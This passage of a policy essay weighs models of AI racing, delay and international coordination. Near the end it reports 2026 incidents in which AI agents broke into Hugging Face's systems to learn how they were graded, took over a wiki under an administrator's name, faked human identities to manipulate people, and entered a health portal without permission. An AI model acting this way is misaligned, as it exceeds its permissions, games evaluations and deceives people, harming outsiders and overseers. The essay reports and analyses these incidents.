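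More surprisingly, when capability matters more, the risk rises from zero to 8% and then to 23% as the teams learn more. In this model, complete ignorance is never worse than knowledge, although when enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everything than to know only about themselves. This is a problem for proposals that developers share test results, because those results show who is ahead.

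Much of this depends on the teams choosing only once. None of them can see a rival cutting corners and respond, and they can't all agree to wait. Real developers choose again every few months, partly in response to what they see their rivals doing. The model also assumes that *s* = 1 guarantees safety, which leaves out the hardest cases, where an AI might cause a disaster even after its makers have taken every known precaution.

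### A race in which firms can slow down

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model that situation in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The threshold plays much the same role as the edge of Carlsmith's safety range. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, but disaster can strike at any time while that firm is above it. The rate at which disaster strikes, called the hazard, either stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

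Until then, a firm's profit at each moment is

exp(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability)

where *α* is larger than *β*, and both are positive. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises, and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does. If both advance equally, both profit. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*, which is greater than *α* − *β*.

Start with two tied firms exactly at the safety threshold. If both pace, each advances at speed *g*, profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*), and no disaster happens. Per unit of current profit, this is worth

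*P* = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

If both race, profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but the firms move further above the threshold and the danger may grow. Fudenberg and Koh summarize that danger as an effective hazard *λ*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth. Racing then has the value

*R* = 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

Pacing is at least as good as racing when its denominator is no larger, so when *r* − *g*(*α* − *β*) ≤ *r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*. The discount rate cancels, leaving

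*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right-hand side is the growth in profit that the firms give up by advancing at *g* instead of at full speed. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, this corresponds to roughly a 5% annual chance of disaster.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because it loses its own growth and gets nothing in return from a rival that has not slowed. A leader facing a rival that always races will therefore keep racing until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.15 in the example, or about a 14% chance of disaster each year.

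Below the lower cutoff of 0.05, both firms race, and there is no equilibrium in which they pace forever starting from a tie at the threshold. Between 0.05 and the upper cutoff of 0.15, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so each firm does best by doing what the other does. Above 0.15, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing everywhere no longer is.

These cutoffs depend heavily on how profitable AI is. If both profit parameters were three times as large, the cutoffs would be 0.15 and 0.45, and the firms would race at a level of danger that would otherwise have made them stop. Faster safety research lowers the cutoffs, to 0.025 and 0.075 at *g* = 0.75, because the firms then give up less growth by keeping to the safety threshold. Sharing safety research can therefore make restraint easier even if the firms never discuss their speed.

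### Where an agreement adds most

Between the two cutoffs, an agreement can make both firms better off. Suppose the discount rate is 0.2 and the hazard is a constant 0.10 above the threshold. Pacing is then worth 6.7 times a firm's current profit and racing 5 times, so both firms would gain by a third by moving from racing to pacing. But neither can make that move alone. In an example of Fudenberg and Koh's with different parameters, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit if the rival never slows, against 0.3448 if it keeps racing. This is the stag hunt again, so the agreement may need no penalties beyond the prospect of a renewed race.

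In the main version of the model, where each firm sees the other's capability at all times, pacing is an equilibrium exactly when it gives the tied firms at least as high a payoff as racing does. A firm that speeds up can't build a lead, because its rival sees this and speeds up too, and both end up with the racing payoff. So there is no range where, as in the prisoner's dilemma, both firms would do better by pacing but pacing isn't an equilibrium. Such a range would give the strongest case for outside enforcement. Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar result for a wider class of profit functions, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*) times the smallest proportional gain a firm makes from its own development.

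If capabilities stay hidden for a while, there is a range of hazards at which pacing would benefit both firms but is not an equilibrium. Suppose a firm's models become visible, and begin to earn money and create risk, only after a lag *L*. A firm can then race unnoticed during the lag and gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. Between the two cutoffs, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than a critical length. With the same illustrative numbers and a constant hazard above the threshold, that length is about four years at a hazard of 0.10 but only about eight months at 0.06. If the actual lag is a year, the range runs from 0.05 to about 0.065. Above 0.15, pacing can be an equilibrium however long the lag.

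On these numbers, secrecy matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Anything that reveals internal models earlier, such as an outside evaluator working inside the company, shrinks the range where pacing would fail.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it makes restraint easier. They can both be right because their models differ. In Armstrong's model, a team learns how strong its rivals are but can't respond to anything they do. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and that prospect deters the rival. Sharing information should therefore help developers most while they can still react to each other, and it may do harm near the end of a race with a decisive prize.

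In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues find a much wider range of disaster probabilities in which safety would be better for everyone but unsafe developers prevail. In their model, developers who ignore safety move faster, and less successful developers tend to copy more successful ones. If ignoring safety doubles the speed of development and the prize for winning is large, the range is 50% to 83%. Safe developers prevail without help when the probability is higher. When it is lower, risk-taking is better even for the group, so outside rules could hold back useful development.

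Two assumptions explain much of the difference. First, a disaster in this model harms only the developer who took the risk, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it ruins both firms. Second, the prize is so large that retaliation is useless. Han and colleagues added developers who begin safely and then copy their rival's last move, but this made no difference. The more the harm from a future AI accident is confined to the developer who caused it, and the more the winner takes, the more an agreement will need real penalties. Restraint is easier to sustain when an accident would ruin everyone.

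Above the upper cutoff, danger alone seems to be enough to make firms hold back, but only if they start close enough to the safety threshold. If they are already well above it, their existing systems stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up, and the firms lose growth in the meantime. If the hazard is a constant 0.20, which means about an 18% chance of disaster each year, and the other numbers are unchanged, two tied firms will wait for safety to catch up if that takes less than about four years. If it would take longer, both race forever, which is also the more profitable choice for them jointly. Real firms, unlike those in the model, can withdraw a system after deploying it, which would make stopping more attractive.

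In such a case the firms have no reason to make an agreement, and the same is true when the hazard is below the lower cutoff. With a hazard of 0.04, both firms profit from racing, while everyone else faces a 4% chance of disaster every year. Restraint may be worth most to the public here. Governments would have to impose it, and they would need an agreement among themselves if the firms are in different countries.

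### Governments, and firms that misjudge the danger

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Their model counts only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the players cared about the wider losses. A government ought to care about the deaths of its citizens, so on this point the model probably understates how willing states would be to slow down.

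Treating AI development as a race with a finish line probably overstates the pressure on firms, since a firm that falls behind can keep earning money and developing AI. A government, however, may fear that a rival with a decisive strategic advantage would prevent it from doing either. Carlsmith's two-country example shows how much this fear can matter. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country alone rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if your rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you have a strong reason to rush too, since that lowers the risk and leads to a better outcome if humanity survives. If the rival holds back, your choice depends on how much you want to win.

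If extinction is worth 0 and a world led by your country is worth 1, then rushing alone is worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of a world that neither country leads. If the rival holds back, your country does better by also holding back as long as that shared world is worth more than about 0.56. If the shared world's value is halfway between those of a world led by your country and a world led by the rival, the rival-led world must be worth more than about 0.11. Most people would probably value it above that, given that the alternative is extinction. But a government that sees defeat as almost as bad as extinction will accept an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk to win, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma even though the danger is enormous.

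This analysis assumes that the players know how great the danger is. Suppose the true hazard is 0.10 but one firm believes it is 0.03 and races because it thinks racing is in its interest. The other firm estimates the hazard correctly, but 0.10 is below the upper cutoff, so its best reply to a rival that always races is to race as well. Each then loses a quarter of what it could have had. Even if the better-informed firm stopped, the other would keep advancing the frontier and the danger would remain. The most optimistic developer with the means to lead can therefore determine the risk everyone faces.

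Carlsmith makes a related point about states. A state that doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever the others do, and will see no reason to sign an agreement under which everyone slows down. Because it doesn't want the cooperative outcome, its situation is neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. Assurances that others will slow down won't help, and penalties would have to be large enough to make it slow down despite believing that it is giving up something valuable for nothing.

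With such an actor, the useful first step is evidence that both sides accept, which is a reason to agree on shared tests before negotiating limits. The tests might also show that the pessimists are wrong. The safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model is a known number that rises steadily, but real developers have only the limited ability to measure risk that Carlsmith describes, and a firm that overestimates the hazard will give up growth without becoming safer. It is also unclear whether safety research would advance at the same rate whatever the firms do. A slowdown would improve safety less than the model implies if studying more capable models speeds up that research, and more if a race diverts researchers and hides their results.

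## If advanced AI can be controlled and brings abundance

If advanced AI turns out to be fairly easy to control, slowing its development would add little safety and would delay its benefits. If those benefits included cures for most diseases, people would die during the delay who could otherwise have been saved.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought this objection to a wide audience in 2023. In June he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that told people to stop "freaking out" about AI (Guzman, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* 2023). In an October manifesto he wrote, "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

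The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the objection more carefully. He has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity, and he still takes that risk seriously. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world that forgoes superintelligence isn't safe either.

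### What a year of delay costs

The simplest estimate needs only two numbers. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of 8 billion. Suppose AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, so that a year's delay costs 60 million lives. Extinction would cost 8 billion, so cutting its probability by *x* saves 8 billion × *x* lives on average. The two are equal when

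*x* = 60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75%

A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile for people alive now if it cuts extinction risk by more than 0.75 percentage points, for instance from 5% to 4%.

That requirement is hard to meet if AI is easy to control. In the earlier worked example, racing had a 2% chance of catastrophe in the easy world, and burdensome coordination lowered it by one percentage point. If the catastrophe is extinction, that reduction justifies a delay of up to about 16 months. If the risk were only 0.5%, even an agreement that eliminated it wouldn't justify a one-year delay.

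The estimate assumes that AI prevents every death, which is generous. If it prevented a third of them, the break-even point would fall to 0.25 percentage points. The estimate also counts lives rather than years of life. Most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill everyone, and the average person has about 40 years left. If AI gave ten extra years to each person who would otherwise have died, a year's delay would lose 600 million years of life and extinction would lose about 320 billion, so the break-even point would be roughly 0.2 percentage points. The old and the young would have similar amounts to lose only if AI halted aging.

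Slow delivery doesn't similarly reduce the deaths a delay would cause. If cures take ten years to reach everyone, starting a year late still adds about 60 million deaths, spread over the decade. But a year's delay in building more capable AI may not delay the cures by a full year. In a16z's *American Dynamism*, Andreessen himself argues that many of the biggest barriers to AI's benefits are institutional, such as regulation and a shortage of infrastructure. If clinical trials and hospitals are the bottleneck, they would hold up the cures whether or not AI companies slowed down.

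Some omissions make delay look less harmful than it is. Besides saving lives, AI might make them much better, and it might help prevent other disasters, such as engineered pandemics. Leaving out people who don't yet exist makes delay look more harmful than it is, and this omission makes by far the biggest difference.

### Whose lives count

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom compared delay with extinction, counting everyone who might ever live. If civilization could last a billion years, delaying technological progress by a year would lose about a billionth of civilization's value, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of 10 million years, which is roughly the figure he gave. He concluded that utilitarians should care much more about making technological progress safe than about making it fast.

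The 2026 paper deliberately considers only people alive now. It first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom assumes, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

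The 97% figure says nothing about whether to wait, because "never" is the only alternative in that calculation. Bostrom's next model allows a delay. If *p* is the initial risk, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the death rate before launch and *m*₁ the death rate afterwards, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln( *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) )

or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results:

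| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| **10%** | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| **50%** | Launch now | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| **90%** | Launch now | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waits are longest when safety work proceeds at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if the work is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

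These waits are probably too short because Bostrom's model turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. At that rate, 200 million people would die in the first year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. The real rate is lower because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. With a rate of 0.75% in the formula, the wait at 20% risk and 10% annual progress rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. At 1% risk and the same rate of progress, launching immediately is still optimal under the formula, so Bostrom's conclusion holds better in the world the optimists expect than in a dangerous one.

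Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" under present circumstances. A commenter on the paper predicted that people would quote it in support of going faster, although its calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that an analysis of existing people's interests can be one part of a more complicated view. Bostrom also writes that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

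Few governments hold either pure view. If a government gave all future generations together ten times the weight of the present one, it would count extinction as 11 times as bad as in the simple estimate. A year's delay would then break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points, which even a fairly modest safety program might achieve.

### When to pause

Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the years before AGI exists from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, then 25% a year for another year, which removes nearly half the risk in about 16 months. He finds that a pause of months or a few years is often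 best, and that it can be worth reaching AGI sooner to begin that pause. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumed these rates rather than measuring them, so his advice depends on the guess that safety work is unusually productive during a late pause.

Even so, the advice gives an optimist a reason to want an agreement. A developer with a long lead can pause alone, but Bostrom puts any current lead at a few months. If American and Chinese projects are level when dangerous systems are about to appear, neither can pause without falling behind. He suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centers are idle. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, and he is much warier of an open-ended ban. But someone who wants to go quickly now and pause briefly later needs a way to agree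 on that pause with rivals, and negotiators might have to start years before the pause.

### How much risk is extra income worth?

The benefit considered so far is longer life, but abundance also means higher incomes. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction higher incomes could justify. He first models how long to keep running an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* of 10% a year, but has a chance *δ* of ending humanity in each year of use. Jones says his values of *δ* are completely made up.

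Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. Running the AI for one more year gains *g* and loses *δ* × *v*. If *g* is 10% of a year's consumption and *δ* is 1%, the loss is 6%, so people should keep it running. As they get richer, *v* rises, because an extra dollar means less to them while being alive still means as much. They should stop when *v* reaches *g*/*δ*, which is 10 in this example.

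How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer, which economists describe with a number *γ*. If *γ* is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar, and if *γ* is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. When *γ* is 1, *v* equals 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1 and reaches 10 when people are 57% richer, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If *δ* is 2%, the losses exceed the gains even in the first year, so people should not use the AI at all.

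Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start, and allows AI to lengthen lives. When *γ* is 2, the value of the future is

*W* = 7/*d* − 1/(*d* + *g*)

where *d* is 1% plus the annual death rate. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so *W* = 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, *W* rises to 341.7. Someone who must choose between using AI immediately and never using it should therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise *W* only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%, because income can never add more than the missing 25.

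The benefit of longer life has no such ceiling. If AI also halves the death rate, *d* falls from 2% to 1.5%, *W* rises to 458, and the acceptable risk jumps to 29%. The optimist's case therefore depends much more on AI extending life than on AI making people rich.

These limits, like Bostrom's 97%, come from a choice between starting now and never starting. Jones's equations also give the loss from starting a year later. The last two columns below use them to show by how many percentage points the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to make up for that loss, assuming the risk is already small.

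| *γ* | Now or never: faster growth | Now or never: longer lives too | One-year delay: faster growth | One-year delay: longer lives too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.01** | 35% | 57% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| **2** | 4.9% | 29% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **3** | 1.9% | 26.5% | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Except in the top right corner, the risk reduction needed to justify a year's delay is smaller than the simple estimate of 0.75 percentage points. A person could accept a 29% risk rather than give up AI forever, and still think it worth waiting a year to reduce that risk by one percentage point.

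When Jones gives the distant future more weight, the acceptable risk in a world where AI halves the death rate rises to about 91%, whereas Bostrom concluded in 2003 that concern for the future favors caution. The distinction between "never" and "later" also helps explain this surprising difference. In Jones's model, people who refuse the gamble permanently lose the longer lives and the faster population growth that follows from fewer deaths, while in Bostrom's argument a civilization that delays still gets its future later. Jones acknowledges that delaying AI may be best while safety work is lowering the risk. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and notes that many would disagree.

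### Preventing a war over the lead

None of these calculations accounts for who controls the AI. Even if it works perfectly, countries may fight over who gets it first, and Bostrom lists a major war among the dangers that could come with systems close to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect the risk of preventive war, among other risks, to remain after alignment is solved.

A promise to share may not prevent war, as an invented example shows. Country A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage over country B, and the future they will share or fight over is worth 1. If B attacks now, each side has an even chance of winning everything but loses 0.2 from the war, so each can expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If B waits, it gets whatever A chooses to give it. Both would prefer a deal in which A promises B 0.4 and keeps 0.6. But once A has its advantage, nothing forces it to keep the promise.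 B knows this and may attack.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and controllable AI makes it harder to solve. If A's AI might not obey, B can hope that A won't be able to use its advantage, but if the AI reliably obeys A, B can rely only on A's intentions.

National policy cannot do much here. A can pass a law that promises B a share, but a later government can repeal it. Trade helps while A needs B's minerals or computer chips, but an AI could end that dependence by finding substitutes. B needs something that A cannot easily take back, such as computing centers on B's territory or a joint say over the AI's instructions. That takes a fairly strong international agreement, but the agreement doesn't have to slow AI development.

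If negotiating such an agreement delayed AI by six months, the estimate of deaths from delay implies that about 0.375% of the people alive would die as a result. To justify that, the agreement would have to reduce the chance of a war that killed a tenth of humanity by 3.75 percentage points. If development continued during the talks, the agreement's benefits would only have to outweigh its other drawbacks.

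### Preventing domination

An aligned AI will help the people who control it to rule everyone else if that is what they intend. Even Andreessen's June 2023 essay, written against panic about AI, ends with a call for the West to dominate AI before China does, so he too thinks it matters who controls AI.

How much power the leader gets depends partly on whether AI speeds up its own development. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes Ord's view that a lab that starts a year behind stays about a year behind while progress is steady. But if progress accelerates sharply, the first lab to reach that point could end up many years ahead. Suppose its research becomes ten times faster. A rival that needs another calendar year to reach the same point will by then be ten years behind, measured at the old pace.

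National policy may be enough to stop a company that tries to use such a lead to escape the law. The company has buildings, staff and power lines in some country, whose government can demand audits and require several people to approve the most consequential uses of the AI. A country can also protect its citizens against their own rulers by giving courts and legislatures their own AI systems and checking the government's models for hidden instructions. An international agreement adds less here, because governments seldom enforce treaties on behalf of each other's citizens, and a ruler planning to seize power would sign with no intention of complying. Other countries still have an interest in those safeguards, since a dictator with superintelligence would threaten them too.

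Domestic law fails to protect people in other countries when a government sets out to dominate them. They have no vote there, and the country's legislature may approve of the effort. The threatened countries can seek a binding agreement or rely on their own strength, but relying on strength leads back to a race. An international body powerful enough to prevent domination could also abuse that power.

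The leader also has an incentive to deploy too soon. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger ones. Better safety techniques may therefore not reduce the danger, because they encourage such actors to deploy sooner. A country or company that ignores future generations will deploy earlier than is best for everyone, even if it has the facts right.

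### Sharing the gains

AI could bring abundance to one country without bringing it to others. Bostrom notes that the citizens of the leading country might benefit more than anyone else, but doesn't explore this further. Jones's first model shows why this could affect the politics of risk. When *γ* is 2, using AI is worthwhile as long as the yearly risk stays below *g*/*v*. For an average American, that is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%. For someone with half as much to spend, *v* is 2.5 and the limit is 4%. But if only a fifth of the growth reaches that person, the limit drops to 0.8%. Poorer people may therefore accept more risk than rich people for the same growth rate, but less if most of the gains go elsewhere. Governments that disagree about how fast to go may find it easier to agree on a pace after they decide how to share the gains.

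The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020. A company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever exceed a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. Suppose world output is $100 trillion a year, so the threshold is $1 trillion, and the company has promised 20% of any profits above that. If it made $5 trillion in a year, it would owe $800 billion, which is $100 for every person on Earth or $800 each for the poorest billion.

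The clause's main attraction is that a company can sign it without a treaty and gives up very little by doing so, because it will probably never earn enough to trigger it. However, the clause doesn't bind the government of the company's home country. A government that saw one company earning a twentieth of the world's income would very likely tax it heavily or take it over, and its voters might object to sending the money abroad. An agreement among states could bind governments too and stop companies from moving to whichever country required the least of them.

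Trade would spread some of the gains from AI even if no country promised to share them. Other countries could buy AI-designed medicines, and the patents would eventually expire. But trade would do less for a country whose people now earn their living from call centers or clothing factories, if AI and robots did that work more cheaply elsewhere. Such a country might have little left to sell, and so little money to buy imports even at low prices.

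Later proposals go beyond money to sharing computing power and access to advanced models. Recipients can use these for their own purposes, and a donor can't cut off computing centers in another country as easily as it can stop a payment. Sharing models also spreads any dangerous abilities they have, so donors would probably attach conditions. Similarly, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries renounce nuclear weapons and get help with civilian nuclear technology. No company could offer that bargain by itself. Sharing benefits this way could also help with the commitment problem, since country B has less reason to attack if it already holds part of what it was afraid of losing.

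### Slowing down and coordinating

Abundance considerably weakens the case for slowing AI down. A brief pause around the time AGI appears could still be justified, as could longer waits if the remaining risk is substantial or future generations count for much. Abundance weakens the case for coordination much less, because countries could still go to war or try to dominate one another even if AI is safe. Safe AI would also make attempts at domination more likely to succeed. Agreement is less necessary for sharing the gains, since companies, tax systems and trade can distribute some of them.

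The worked example can show how large those dangers would have to be. Let *x* be the total chance of catastrophe from racing when AI is easy to control, now including war and domination. Cheap coordination cut the risk by a quarter and gave up 1% of the value of a safe future, so it beats racing when

(1 − 0.75*x*) × 99 > (1 − *x*) × 100

which is true when *x* is above about 3.9%. The original figure was 2%, so war and domination would have to add about 1.9 percentage points. Cheap coordination would then be better than racing in both worlds, and so would dominate it. Costly coordination, which halved the risk but gave up 10%, needs *x* to be above about 18%. Both results assume that the agreement reduces the danger of war and domination by as much as it reduces accidents. An agreement that covered only safety tests would not do that, so in a world of safe AI the terms would have to deal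 with who controls the systems and who benefits from them.

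## If AI progress stalls or its effects come slowly

AI may never become powerful enough to bring either the catastrophe or the abundance described in the last two sections. It might stop improving at roughly the level of today's systems, or it might keep improving while hospitals, factories and governments take decades to put it to use. Either possibility weakens the arguments for coordination that rest on extinction or a decisive strategic advantage, so anyone who thinks countries should coordinate however AI turns out needs other reasons in this case.

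### Why the effects might come slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will come slowly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, through a slow series of steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organizations eventually reorganize to get the full benefit.

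Factory owners took about 40 years to reorganize around electricity. They first swapped their steam engines for electric generators and gained little. The large gains came once they realized that electricity could carry power anywhere on the factory floor. They could then rebuild the whole factory around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

Safety concerns slow adoption further, because a developer can't let a system learn by trial and error where errors hurt people, and testing beforehand is a poor substitute. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, and one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat it. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

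These obstacles lie outside the laboratory, so Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds no matter how fast AI methods improve. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) extends it to AI that builds its own successors. He points out that medical treatments would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can safely control it without aligning it. Institutions can hold AI back only while people decide where to use it, so slow adoption offers little protection if AI is hard to control.

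### Adoption in 2026

Narayanan's best evidence is about reliability. An agent that succeeds at 70% of the tasks in a test may get the same 70% right every time, in which case a company can safely hand it those tasks. Or it may fail at any task 30% of the time, and then its chance of completing ten in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Ordinary accuracy scores don't distinguish these cases, so Narayanan's team measured consistency. They also measured whether an agent copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether it can tell if it has succeeded, and whether people can recover from its failures. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

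He also argues that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work before AI. If AI makes that third ten times faster and doesn't change the rest, the job takes 2/3 + 1/30 = 70% of the time it used to, and an engineer gets about 1.4 times as much done. Even if coding took no time at all, that would rise only to 1.5 times.

Other evidence points to very fast uptake. Willison (2026) discusses an OpenAI chart in which daily spending on coding agents by the company's median researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Outside the AI companies, use of a common method for connecting AI agents to corporate data grew fourfold in ten weeks, according to figures from the security firm Netskope in Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*.

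Neither figure refutes Narayanan, whose framework is consistent with people starting to use AI quickly. He predicts that reorganizing work will take decades and says it has barely begun even in software, so his prediction will be hard to test soon. The journalist Derek Thompson rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's views on safety but agrees with them that average economic growth and unemployment below 5% are what you would expect from a normal technology. But electric generators were common for decades before they affected productivity statistics, so such figures can't rule out larger effects later. So far the evidence fits slow economic effects better than sudden ones.

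Misuse is different because an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company first. Narayanan and Kapoor make this distinction themselves in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) and rely on a separate argument for misuse.

### Resilience instead of restriction

That argument supports resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA to guard against biological weapons. Governments can help schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix weaknesses that hackers could exploit. These defenses work whether or not the attacker used AI.

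Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation, the policy of restricting who can build or obtain powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, since its core methods are public, and openly available models trail the best ones by at most a few months. Keeping a dangerous capability scarce would therefore require increasingly intrusive controls, and a country that had relied on scarcity would be very vulnerable if a model leaked.

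They do accept some limited measures. They think evaluating a model before its release could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest intervention. *AI as Normal Technology* also lists international cooperation, early warning systems and mandatory reporting of harmful incidents among policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be. So two of the best-known skeptics of AI catastrophe support the weaker forms of coordination.

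Another of their arguments suggests that states might not need much international coordination. They expected accidents to do most of their harm in whichever country had failed to regulate the use of AI, as with nuclear power, so each government would have its own reason to be careful. They set aside cyberattacks on other countries, which they treated as deliberate misuse. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, apparently without anyone having told them to, which doesn't fit well as either an accident or deliberate misuse.

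### Is existing AI dangerous enough?

Wood argues that AI is already dangerous enough that it could cause incidents that harm many people. Even if it stopped improving, he says, engineers would find ways to get more out of it, and the risks would grow. He thinks AI can help angry people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and that an attack could do more damage than the attacker intended because AI systems are so opaque. The incidents of 2026 partly test this argument.

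The best documented case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents entered its systems to find out how OpenAI was grading them on a test. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database. Elcomsoft recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was operating the agents, and that OpenAI identified them as its own five days later. Information Age names Modal Labs as another company that lost data.

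OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. On 26 May they began making some edits under an administrator's name. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that the incident became public only in early September, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for many months. While the UK's government-funded AI Security Institute was testing models, agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. AI agents also entered an Australian government health portal without permission.

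These incidents show that existing AI can harm outsiders, but they don't support Wood's stronger claim that it is likely to harm large numbers of them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, emphasize that the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The incidents better support Wood's point about engineers. As Dubach notes, the agents at Hugging Face depended on tools, permissions and network connections as well as on a model, so people could make such a system more dangerous without improving the model. However, Wood was writing in April 2025, and the models have improved since. The incidents show the kind of AI that would remain if progress stalled now, which may be worse than what he had in mind.

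They are stronger evidence against the idea that accidents stay local. Kapoor and Narayanan now say they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. But if a careless test in one country can damage systems in another, the first country doesn't bear all the harm, and other countries have a reason to care about its rules.

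### What a reporting rule would have changed

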